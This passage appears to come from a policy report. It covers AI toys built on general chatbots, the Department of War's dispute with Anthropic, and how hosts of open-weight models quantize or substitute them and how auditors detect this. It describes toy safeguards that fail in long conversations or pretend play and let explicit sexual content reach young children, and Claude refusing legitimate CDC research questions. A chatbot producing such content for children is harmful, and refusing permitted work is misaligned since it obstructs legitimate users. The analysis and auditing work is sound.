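OpenAI's usage policies did not ban products for children, so FoloToy did not break them merely by selling a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o. When PIRG asked about children's products in 2025, OpenAI pointed to these policies, which required developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. According to *‘Not for Kids’*, which draws on PIRG's later research and appeared on the campaigning news site The Defender, OpenAI also offered developers sample prompts clearly aimed at children.

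FoloToy crossed the recommended limit when its bear, which ran on GPT-4o, produced sexual material for a user who was supposed to be a child. No software at OpenAI or FoloToy stopped the text from reaching the bear's speaker.

OpenAI made its position less clear by also telling PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. Taken literally, that rule would prohibit every OpenAI-powered toy for small children, however harmless its conversation. OpenAI has not acted on that reading. It continued to let toy makers use its models, and its March 2026 statement on the subject relied on the ban on harming minors. A careful toy maker reading both of OpenAI's statements to PIRG in 2025 could reasonably have been unsure whether it was allowed to sell its product.

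Google's rule is much clearer. It forbids developers from using the Gemini API in products directed at people under 18. A Gemini-powered toy for six-year-olds therefore breaks the rule from the day it goes on sale, even if it never gives a bad answer. Anyone can check compliance by reading the box, whereas PIRG had to talk to Kumma for up to an hour to find its worst failures.

A flat ban also excludes useful products. Murray and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot improved the results of elementary school pupils learning English. Google doesn't seem to have applied its rule very strictly. It published a case study that Murray and colleagues read as implying that Gemini helps provide the safeguards in Miko's robots, which Miko sells for children aged 5 to 10. Using Gemini to check another model's answers is arguably safer than letting it talk to the child, but a ban on use in children's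 products would seem to cover both.

### Signing up as a toy maker

PIRG's March 2026 study, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, tested how OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic sign up new developers. Futurism reports that the first four asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

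Once they had access, the researchers built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes each time. None of these three developers put up a barrier that would have slowed a toy maker down at the start. The researchers did not put a toy on the market, so the exercise can't show how long a real one would have lasted before a developer noticed it.

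OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets 18, which makes the contrast sharper. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the study, told Futurism that if she ran an AI company she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were making a product for children. OpenAI gave up an obvious way of compiling one when it dropped registration in 2022. By asking about this at sign-up, a developer could identify the honest applicants who needed advice, and would have a simple reason to close the account of anyone who had lied, though the question wouldn't stop dishonest applicants.

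PIRG also searched for toys already on sale and found more than two dozen advertised as running on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. The Defender reports 20 toys using OpenAI's technology, including Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur for children aged 4 to 8, and a teddy bear sold at Walmart. Futurism reports at least five advertised as using Gemini, despite Google's ban.

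These counts depend heavily on what sellers chose to advertise. Some may have used a famous name to sell a toy that runs on a cheaper model, and others name no model on the box, so the true number could be lower or higher. Curio, for instance, named OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print, in a list of companies that might receive a child's information.

### Whose job it is to protect the child

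OpenAI says that developers who use its models must keep minors safe, and that its policies bind every developer using its programming interface. It says it takes action against those who break the policies and runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help prevent harm to minors. In 2025 it also told PIRG that it gave developers some tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy makers had to use those tools, or whether any did.

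Much of the duty should arguably fall on the toy maker, because it decides how the toy talks, how long a conversation can last, what the toy remembers and which answers a filter should block. The 2025 tests suggest that these decisions make a large difference. Curio's Grok and Kumma both seem to have relied at least partly on OpenAI's models, yet Grok's safeguards kept working in long conversations and Kumma's did not. Subodha Kumar, a Temple University professor quoted by Bacon, says Kumma let a full language model respond freely, whereas other toys may combine a model with programmed restrictions.

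But OpenAI knew more than FoloToy about how its model fails, and it had the power to refuse access. It used that power only after a consumer group had published the evidence, which suggests that its monitoring either missed the problem or didn't lead to action. FoloToy didn't claim on its website in 2025 to have put strong safeguards in the bear. A system that leaves child safety to deployers works only if they are conscientious or someone checks them. Cross similarly objected in March 2026 that developers that have not released child-safe chatbots of their own let anyone with a credit card build a chatbot for children from the same technology.

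Miko has defended its own robot rather than the general practice of building toys on chatbots meant for adults. It told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that the robot beats leading general-purpose models on the company's internal child-safety benchmarks and holds a children's privacy certificate. It also pointed out that PIRG's 2026 report had named Miko as the platform with the most consistent safeguards. PIRG's finding is stronger evidence than the internal benchmarks because PIRG had no reason to flatter the company.

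### Seven toys in 2026

PIRG tested seven AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, published in November 2026. In CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*, an associate at PIRG's Maryland branch said all seven gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects. Two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, and two (the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny) discussed explicit sexual topics.

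Both toys were sold for children as young as three. Their answers were suitable for a child at first, but not in longer conversations. In KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*, Cross said that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. She added that it took extended questioning to reach that point. A toy that ended each conversation after ten minutes and started afresh might well have passed the same test.

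A time limit alone would not have been enough for the panda, because it had a long-term memory and could resume a conversation a month later. Turning it off and on did not restore its safeguards. An older sibling could spend an evening getting the panda to talk about sex, and a younger child could play with it weeks later with that conversation still in its memory. Testers of such a toy have to count everything it remembers as part of the conversation.

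Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that PIRG's testers had already got the bunny to discuss sexual practices in detail in 2025, when its maker was marketing it as using OpenAI technology. Suspending FoloToy did not fix the wider problem. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for the bunny's 2026 results without knowing which model it was running by then.

Other toys had improved, including Kumma and Miko 3, according to ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk*. In 2025, Miko's robot had shaken its head and looked frightened when users wanted to leave. It no longer tried to keep them from leaving, and parents could now turn off its chatbot while keeping its games and stories. Landymore had guessed in 2025 that FoloToy's overhaul consisted largely of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. If OpenAI's account of the suspension is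 right, something else must have improved Kumma, perhaps FoloToy's own filters or another developer's model.

Testers other than PIRG, a campaigning organisation, have also found serious faults. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable", based on tests of Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem. The organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute later tested five toys available on Amazon and failed them all. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers* reports that most of the five refused direct questions about sex or violence, but some discussed sexual topics in detail or acted out violent scenes during pretend play.

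That result should worry toy makers who test their products mainly by asking blunt questions. Small children play pretend with stuffed animals, so tests of any talking toy should include pretend play. The institute also found that transcripts of conversations often left out words or whole sentences, so a parent who relied on them to check on the toy could miss the passage that mattered.

### Shops and legislators step in

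Retailers acted more broadly than the developers had. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed online listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged. In November 2026 Amazon told Denver7, for *Are AI toys safe for kids?*, that it had "removed some products to review claims". On 23 November more than 150 groups and experts, led by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys altogether. By 2 December Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*.

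Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before they sell AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements. The rule applies even if a parent can switch off a toy's AI features. It also covers toys labelled for ages 14 and up if they are designed or marketed for younger children. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said that a few toys had got past the rule and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which brands to approve.

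Amazon removed products from Miko and Curio, whose toys had done comparatively well in PIRG's tests, as well as from GoLabs and Alilo. It was evidently removing unapproved brands and not just toys that had failed. This approach is crude, but it lets a shop stop selling a toy without knowing which model the toy runs on. It doesn't affect toys that companies sell from their own websites, as FoloToy did with Kumma in 2025. Walmart told Giella that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements. According to Fairplay, eBay had not followed Amazon's example by early December.

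In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 24 November, lasts five years, covers toys for children aged 12 and younger, and takes effect on 22 February 2027. New York can fine violators up to $15,000 per violation per day, according to WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026).

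In those states, what OpenAI permits will matter much less, because a toy maker that follows the developer's policy will still be unable to sell a toy that the moratorium covers. The two laws set different age limits, so a toy designed for 14-year-olds could be illegal in California and legal in New York. If a toy is sold without a stated age, as Kumma was in 2025, regulators may have to decide whom it is meant for.

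There are still few rules elsewhere. National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety* describes a federal bill that would ban AI chatbots in toys, and a Pennsylvania bill proposed a three-year moratorium. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were marketing AI toys deceptively, according to a release from Duckworth's office, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026).

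Bans on making and selling toys also do nothing about the ones children already have. The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay asked them to notify past buyers and offer refunds. Until someone notifies buyers, a family that bought the panda may not know that its safeguards can wear off or that switching it off won't restore them.

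## The US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded that Anthropic remove these limits instead of quietly exceeding them itself. When Anthropic refused, the department excluded the company from its supply chain.

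### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for these customers was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had contained the two exclusions from the start.

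For about two years, the department did not treat the exclusions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The court's account of the facts includes no case of the department using Claude for either excluded purpose.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its limits and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include similar wording in every contract for AI services.

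Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or an essential supplier.

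Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute authorised him to impose that bar.

### What other developers accepted

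OpenAI announced its own deal with the department at about the same time. In a staff memo that a news site later published, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". His remark is weak evidence of what the layer does, because he was criticising a rival that had just won business his company was losing, and the California court does not set out OpenAI's terms. If the layer blocks some outputs, OpenAI may have kept an enforced limit where Anthropic wanted a contractual one.

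Hegseth's January order is a better guide to what the department expects of other developers. Under an "any lawful use" clause, a developer can warn the department that a model is unsuited to a task, but it cannot forbid the task if it is lawful. Hegseth said that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that the rest accepted this limit, although he said it while pressing Anthropic to sign.

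### What Anthropic can see on classified networks

Anthropic cannot directly observe how the department uses Claude or read the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. The two exclusions were contractually binding, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If the department had broken them, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, an official or the press.

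Anthropic also cannot change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. Claude does not receive updates as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. This account comes mainly from Anthropic's witnesses, who had a reason to play down the company's control. But the government offered no evidence against it and dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use.

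A central claim in the department's case had been that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made this claim in the four-page memo he wrote behind the designation, and repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March. His second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

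This remaining risk is real, but it applies to any developer, since any of them could train a hidden fault into its next model. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two kinds of reason

One of Anthropic's reasons for the limit, which Amodei gave Michael by email, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, given how serious a mistake could be. He wrote on 15 January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. This reason depends on how far Claude has been tested, so if a later model passed suitable tests, Anthropic would need another reason to keep the limit.

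The other objection was that some uses are wrong, or that the law does not govern them properly. Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance of Americans possible, which existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies might be able to combine records that no human staff would have had time to read. In a January essay, Amodei called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. Better models would make this objection more pressing, because they would be better at surveillance.

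Anthropic based its ban on autonomous weapons mostly on reliability and its ban on mass surveillance mostly on the state of the law. But it also raised a reliability concern about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. And it told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values, a reason that applies to both bans. Michael could reasonably have wondered whether any test result would have changed Anthropic's mind about weapons.

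### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The department has a good case for rejecting limits of the second kind. Voters choose the government, Congress makes the laws and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic. If each supplier wrote its own rules for war, the armed forces' options would depend partly on whose software they had bought. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

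According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. This was a practical difficulty, because even a well-meaning supplier might be slow to answer, and a commander cannot plan an operation that depends on a phone call to a software company. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. The call requirement alone would have been enough to worry a careful customer, though the two sides could have tried to agree on exceptions in advance.

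The "all lawful uses" clause addresses whether a use is legal, but not whether the model is reliable enough for it. A law can permit the military to let a model choose targets even if the model does it badly. Anthropic knew more than most about how Claude fails, and the department was well equipped to check, since it tests each new model on prompts that resemble its intended uses. A test that both sides accepted could have replaced a flat ban on autonomous weapons. As the court describes it, the clause did not require a model to pass a test before it was used in such weapons, although other military rules might.

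The department's complaint that Claude is unpredictable also supports Anthropic, because a model that might fail to help in a planned operation is not ready to run a weapon alone. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a black box.

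On surveillance, the department can reply that a company that finds the law inadequate should ask Congress to change it. That is a strong reply to a company that tries to stop the government, but Anthropic was only refusing to supply the tool, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. If the department can switch vendors, Anthropic's refusal is not much of a veto. The department's argument would be stronger if every leading developer had the same rule, or if Claude were very hard to replace. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he saw some risk that Claude would be hard to replace.

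The department was therefore entitled to choose a supplier that set no limits beyond the law, and Anthropic was entitled to decline to sell Claude for uses it thought unsafe or wrong. It is harder to say whether the department should also be able to stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The department has some reason to want this, because Anthropic's limits could affect it through a contractor's software. That reason does not apply to contractors' other business or to civilian agencies.

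### Two laws and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the company challenged both designations on 9 March. The California case concerned a procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

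Anthropic won in California. The procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. Among other evidence, the court cited a 4 March email from Michael to Amodei, sent the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The court added that the department remained free to pick another supplier.

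In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the department.

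FASCSA covers risks from "any person", including the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading FASCSA as also requiring malice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

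Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges in the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply updates. They did not need to find that Anthropic could intervene in a running model. This brings the ruling close to the department's more defensible worry, that a limit trained into a model could take effect at a bad moment. But developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading a great many of them "manipulate" their products.

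The majority also relied on two incidents. According to Steptoe, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms. The California court had examined what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, which has stricter safeguards. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

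In the second incident, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The California record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The refusals at the health agency show that a limit meant for the public can obstruct legitimate government work, but neither incident is good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage an operation.

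The courts also disagreed about why the department acted. The D.C. majority found that the department was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to the company's advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The refusal clearly mattered, since Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to it. But Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk, which makes it hard to believe that the company's public statements played no part.

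### Where the case stands

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if any that the department disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

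On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to grant the request because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

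As of the start of December, the California injunction still blocks Anthropic's designation under the procurement law and related actions by other agencies. The designation under FASCSA is in force, so the department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Mondaq advises that contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

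## Hosting companies that run open-weight models under other settings and heavier loads

A company that hosts an open-weight model decides how precisely to store the model's numbers, how long an input to accept and how many customers to serve at once. Anthropic could write its limits on Claude into a contract, but the developer of an open-weight model often has no dealings with its hosts beyond the licence, so its recommended settings are only advice. A host has a financial reason to depart from them, because chips are expensive and their memory limits how many people can use a model at once.

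### How much memory a conversation needs

For each token, a model's attention mechanism computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It uses a token's value when that token's key matches a later token's query. Recomputing all the keys and values for every new token would be very slow, so the software keeps them in the chip's memory, in a key-value cache, while the conversation lasts. The cache grows by the same amount with every token, whether the user or the model wrote it.

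Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, has 48 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 4 heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token takes up:

2 × 48 × 4 × 128 × 2 bytes = 98,304 bytes, or 96 KiB

The first factor of 2 accounts for the cache storing both a key and a value. A conversation at the model's native length of 32,768 tokens needs 3 GiB of cache, and one at the extended length of 131,072 tokens needs 12 GiB.

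The model's roughly 30.5 billion parameters, also called weights, need much more memory. At 16 bits each, they fill 61 GB, or 57 GiB. The model uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, but the host has to keep them all in memory because the next token may need different ones. On a chip with 80 GB of memory, the weights and the software's working space would leave roughly 15 GiB for conversations. That is enough for 80 conversations of 2,048 tokens, five of 32,768 or one of 131,072. One customer with a very long document can therefore use as much memory as 64 customers with short questions.

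A host that runs out of memory can add chips, make customers wait or refuse long inputs. It can also store the weights, the cache or both with fewer bits. The table shows how many conversations would then fit on the same chip, ignoring the small amount of extra data that compression needs.

| Weights | Cache | Memory left for conversations | Conversations of 32,768 tokens | Conversations of 131,072 tokens |
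|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 15 GiB | 5 | 1 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 15 GiB | 10 | 2 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 43 GiB | 14 | 3 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | 43 GiB | 28 | 7 |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | 58 GiB | 38 | 9 |

With both at 8 bits, the host could fit 28 long conversations instead of five. The real gain might be smaller, because the chip would still have to process them all fast enough, but the saving is large enough to tempt honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

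### What compression and load do to the answers

Quantization rounds each number to one of a limited set of levels. In a simple version, 8 bits allow 256 levels and 4 bits allow 16. If a group of weights lies between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.42 stays at 0.42 with 256 levels but becomes 0.47 with 16. Most of these errors are harmless, but if rounding changes even one token early in a long answer, the rest of the answer can change too.

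How much harm this does depends on the model and the method. Gnani.AI's 8-bit version of Evon did about as well as the original. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports a worse result for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Of the 19 hosted versions it compared, the six sold as 8-bit or "Turbo" scored on average 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit versions on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

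These figures are weak evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 9-point difference amounts to fewer than three problems. Gao and colleagues also give the largest gap between hosts on AIME as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights already stored at about 4 bits, so it isn't clear why an 8-bit version should lose so much. Differences in the hosts' software could account for some of the gap.

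Customers can easily find out that a host refuses long inputs, but a drop in quality on the inputs it accepts is harder to notice. The 19 versions of gpt-oss-120B kept at least 90 percent accuracy on long-text tests for inputs of up to 90,000 to 130,000 tokens, depending on the version.

Even a host that runs a model uncompressed can give different answers when it is busy. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Hosting software processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent the same input to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times. Although the model was set to always pick the most likely token, it produced 80 different outputs.

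Qwen3-30B-A3B and similar models send each token to a few of their many specialised parts. Other customers' requests in the same batch can affect which parts handle it. The resulting variation in output is usually harmless, but it means that nobody can check a host just by repeating a request and looking for identical text.

### Moonshot checks the hosts of its Kimi models

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes its Kimi K2 models and sells access to them through its own service. K2 is known for tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request for other software to carry out, such as a web search. If the request has the wrong format, the software can't carry it out, and an agent may fail at a task the model is able to do. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot AI complains that K2's performance is "inconsistent across API vendors" and that customers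 had no easy way to check it.

Moonshot published a verifier in 2025 to give them one. It sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents a version with 2,000 of the prompts, explains the scoring. The main score depends on whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's copy also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host's copy also made. The verifier combines them into an F1 score:

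F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of about 0.73 or more is a rough pass. The verifier separately checks whether each tool call has the right format. The prompts average about 4,300 characters and the longest has about 36,000, so a host could pass while handling much longer inputs badly.

In 2025, some hosts' tool calling was only 61 to 72 percent similar to that of a reference version, according to Karvonen and colleagues, who do not name the hosts. The similarity measure used coarse statistics, so it may not be on the same scale as the 0.73 pass mark.

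Moonshot widened the project in April 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark results users had seen came from the wrong settings for temperature and top-p. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. In response, Moonshot made its recommended temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95 mandatory whenever the model reasons before answering, but only on its own service. Other hosts' results still differed from Moonshot's, and the company says its tests showed that this was widespread.

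The wider verifier has six checks. A host must first show that it enforces the required settings. The other checks include OCRBench, a five-minute test of whether the model can read text in images, and MMMU Pro, which tests the model on more varied pictures. The verifier also keeps the 2025 check of tool calling. SWE-bench tests whether the model can complete programming tasks as an agent, but Moonshot has not published its version because it needs a separate test environment.

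The remaining check uses AIME 2025 and allows up to 98,304 tokens of output. Moonshot included it because short benchmarks may not reveal cache faults or damage from quantization. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a conversation of that length would take up 9 GiB of cache, so a heavily loaded host has the most reason to save memory on long answers. Those answers are probably the best place to look for the effects of doing so.

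Moonshot's announcement lists only its own scores: 98.4 on AIME, 91.0 on OCRBench and 78.8 on MMMU Pro. The company promised a public table of other hosts' results, and it now lets hosts test new models before release. Customers are unlikely to run all the checks themselves, since Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run them on two servers with eight chips each.

Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it benefits when customers distrust them. But an independent attempt to run K2 suggests the problem was real, although Moonshot's own files caused part of it.

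### Honest errors in running Kimi K2

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of running the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use. On about 4,000 prompts from the verifier, Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls and no invalid ones. The engineer's copy made 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones, although it used the weights that Moonshot had published.

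The prompt format caused most of the missing calls. Kimi K2 needs a marker after the user's message to show that it is the model's turn to reply. Moonshot's files included a function that could add the marker, but it accepted the option to do so only through a catch-all for extra settings. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only named options, so it dropped this one without an error message. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Moonshot fixed the fault by naming the option in the function.

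Another problem arose when an earlier tool call had no text with it. vLLM turned the empty text into a small data structure, and Moonshot's template pasted a printout of that structure into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle text in either form.

vLLM also discarded usable tool calls because of their labels. It expected a label such as "functions.search:2" and failed when the model wrote "search:2". The model tended to do this when earlier messages, written by another system, contained labels in the shorter form. Moonshot's own service rewrites such labels before the model receives them, but the engineer's setup did not include that step.

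After the fixes, the engineer's copy made about 1,000 valid calls (the account gives both 971 and 1,007) and more than 300 invalid ones. Some of the invalid calls were to tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent. The copy's F1 score was 0.84, well above the pass mark, even though 24 percent of its tool calls were invalid, so deployers have reason to check the rate of invalid calls as well as the F1 score.

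Moonshot's service includes corrections that did not come with the weights, so comparing a host with it tests more than whether the host runs the right model. A customer who saw only the first result might have accused the host of secretly substituting a cheaper model, when the host had only installed standard software.

### Detecting a compressed or substituted model

Some hosts misrepresent which model they run. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46 percent of services failed a check of the model's identity. One service sold as GPT-5 appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

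A host could in principle prove mathematically that it had run the right model, but one system takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Testers therefore rely on statistics. For an open-weight model, they can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the host's. Two correct copies will often answer the same prompt differently because their output is partly random, so testers need many answers.

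One method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), collects a set of answers from each side and measures how far apart the two sets are, for example by comparing them character by character. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose an alternative that looks less suspicious to a host, because it sends each prompt only once. The tester also gets 100 answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy. The trusted copy then scores all the answers by how unexpected their words are, and the tester works out where the host's answer ranks:

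r = (trusted answers with a lower score + a random share of any ties) / 100

If the host runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The tester repeats this for n prompts, sorts the results from lowest to highest and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

Here r_i is the i-th lowest result. With 100 prompts, evenly spread results would be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, and ω² would be very small. The tester concludes that the models differ if chance alone would produce an ω² as large as the one observed less than 5 percent of the time.

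Zhu and colleagues tried this on three small models, replacing from 0% to 100% of the host's answers with answers from a compressed version of the model. The table gives the average chance of detection over that range.

| Model | 4-bit, rank test | 4-bit, MMD | 8-bit, rank test | 8-bit, MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
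| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A test that raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time would score about 0.05 even if it detected nothing. The rank test was therefore useless for detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma, and MMD was hardly better. The rank test scored much higher, 0.86 to 0.90, at detecting hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training.

The statistical test's failure to distinguish 8-bit models' answers from the original model's is partly reassuring, because customers with short questions probably won't notice a difference either. But Zhu and colleagues cut every answer off at 30 tokens, so their result is weak evidence about long answers, in which small errors can build up over more tokens.

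Karvonen and colleagues learn much more from each token by removing the randomness. A model gives every possible next token a score. Common hosting software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

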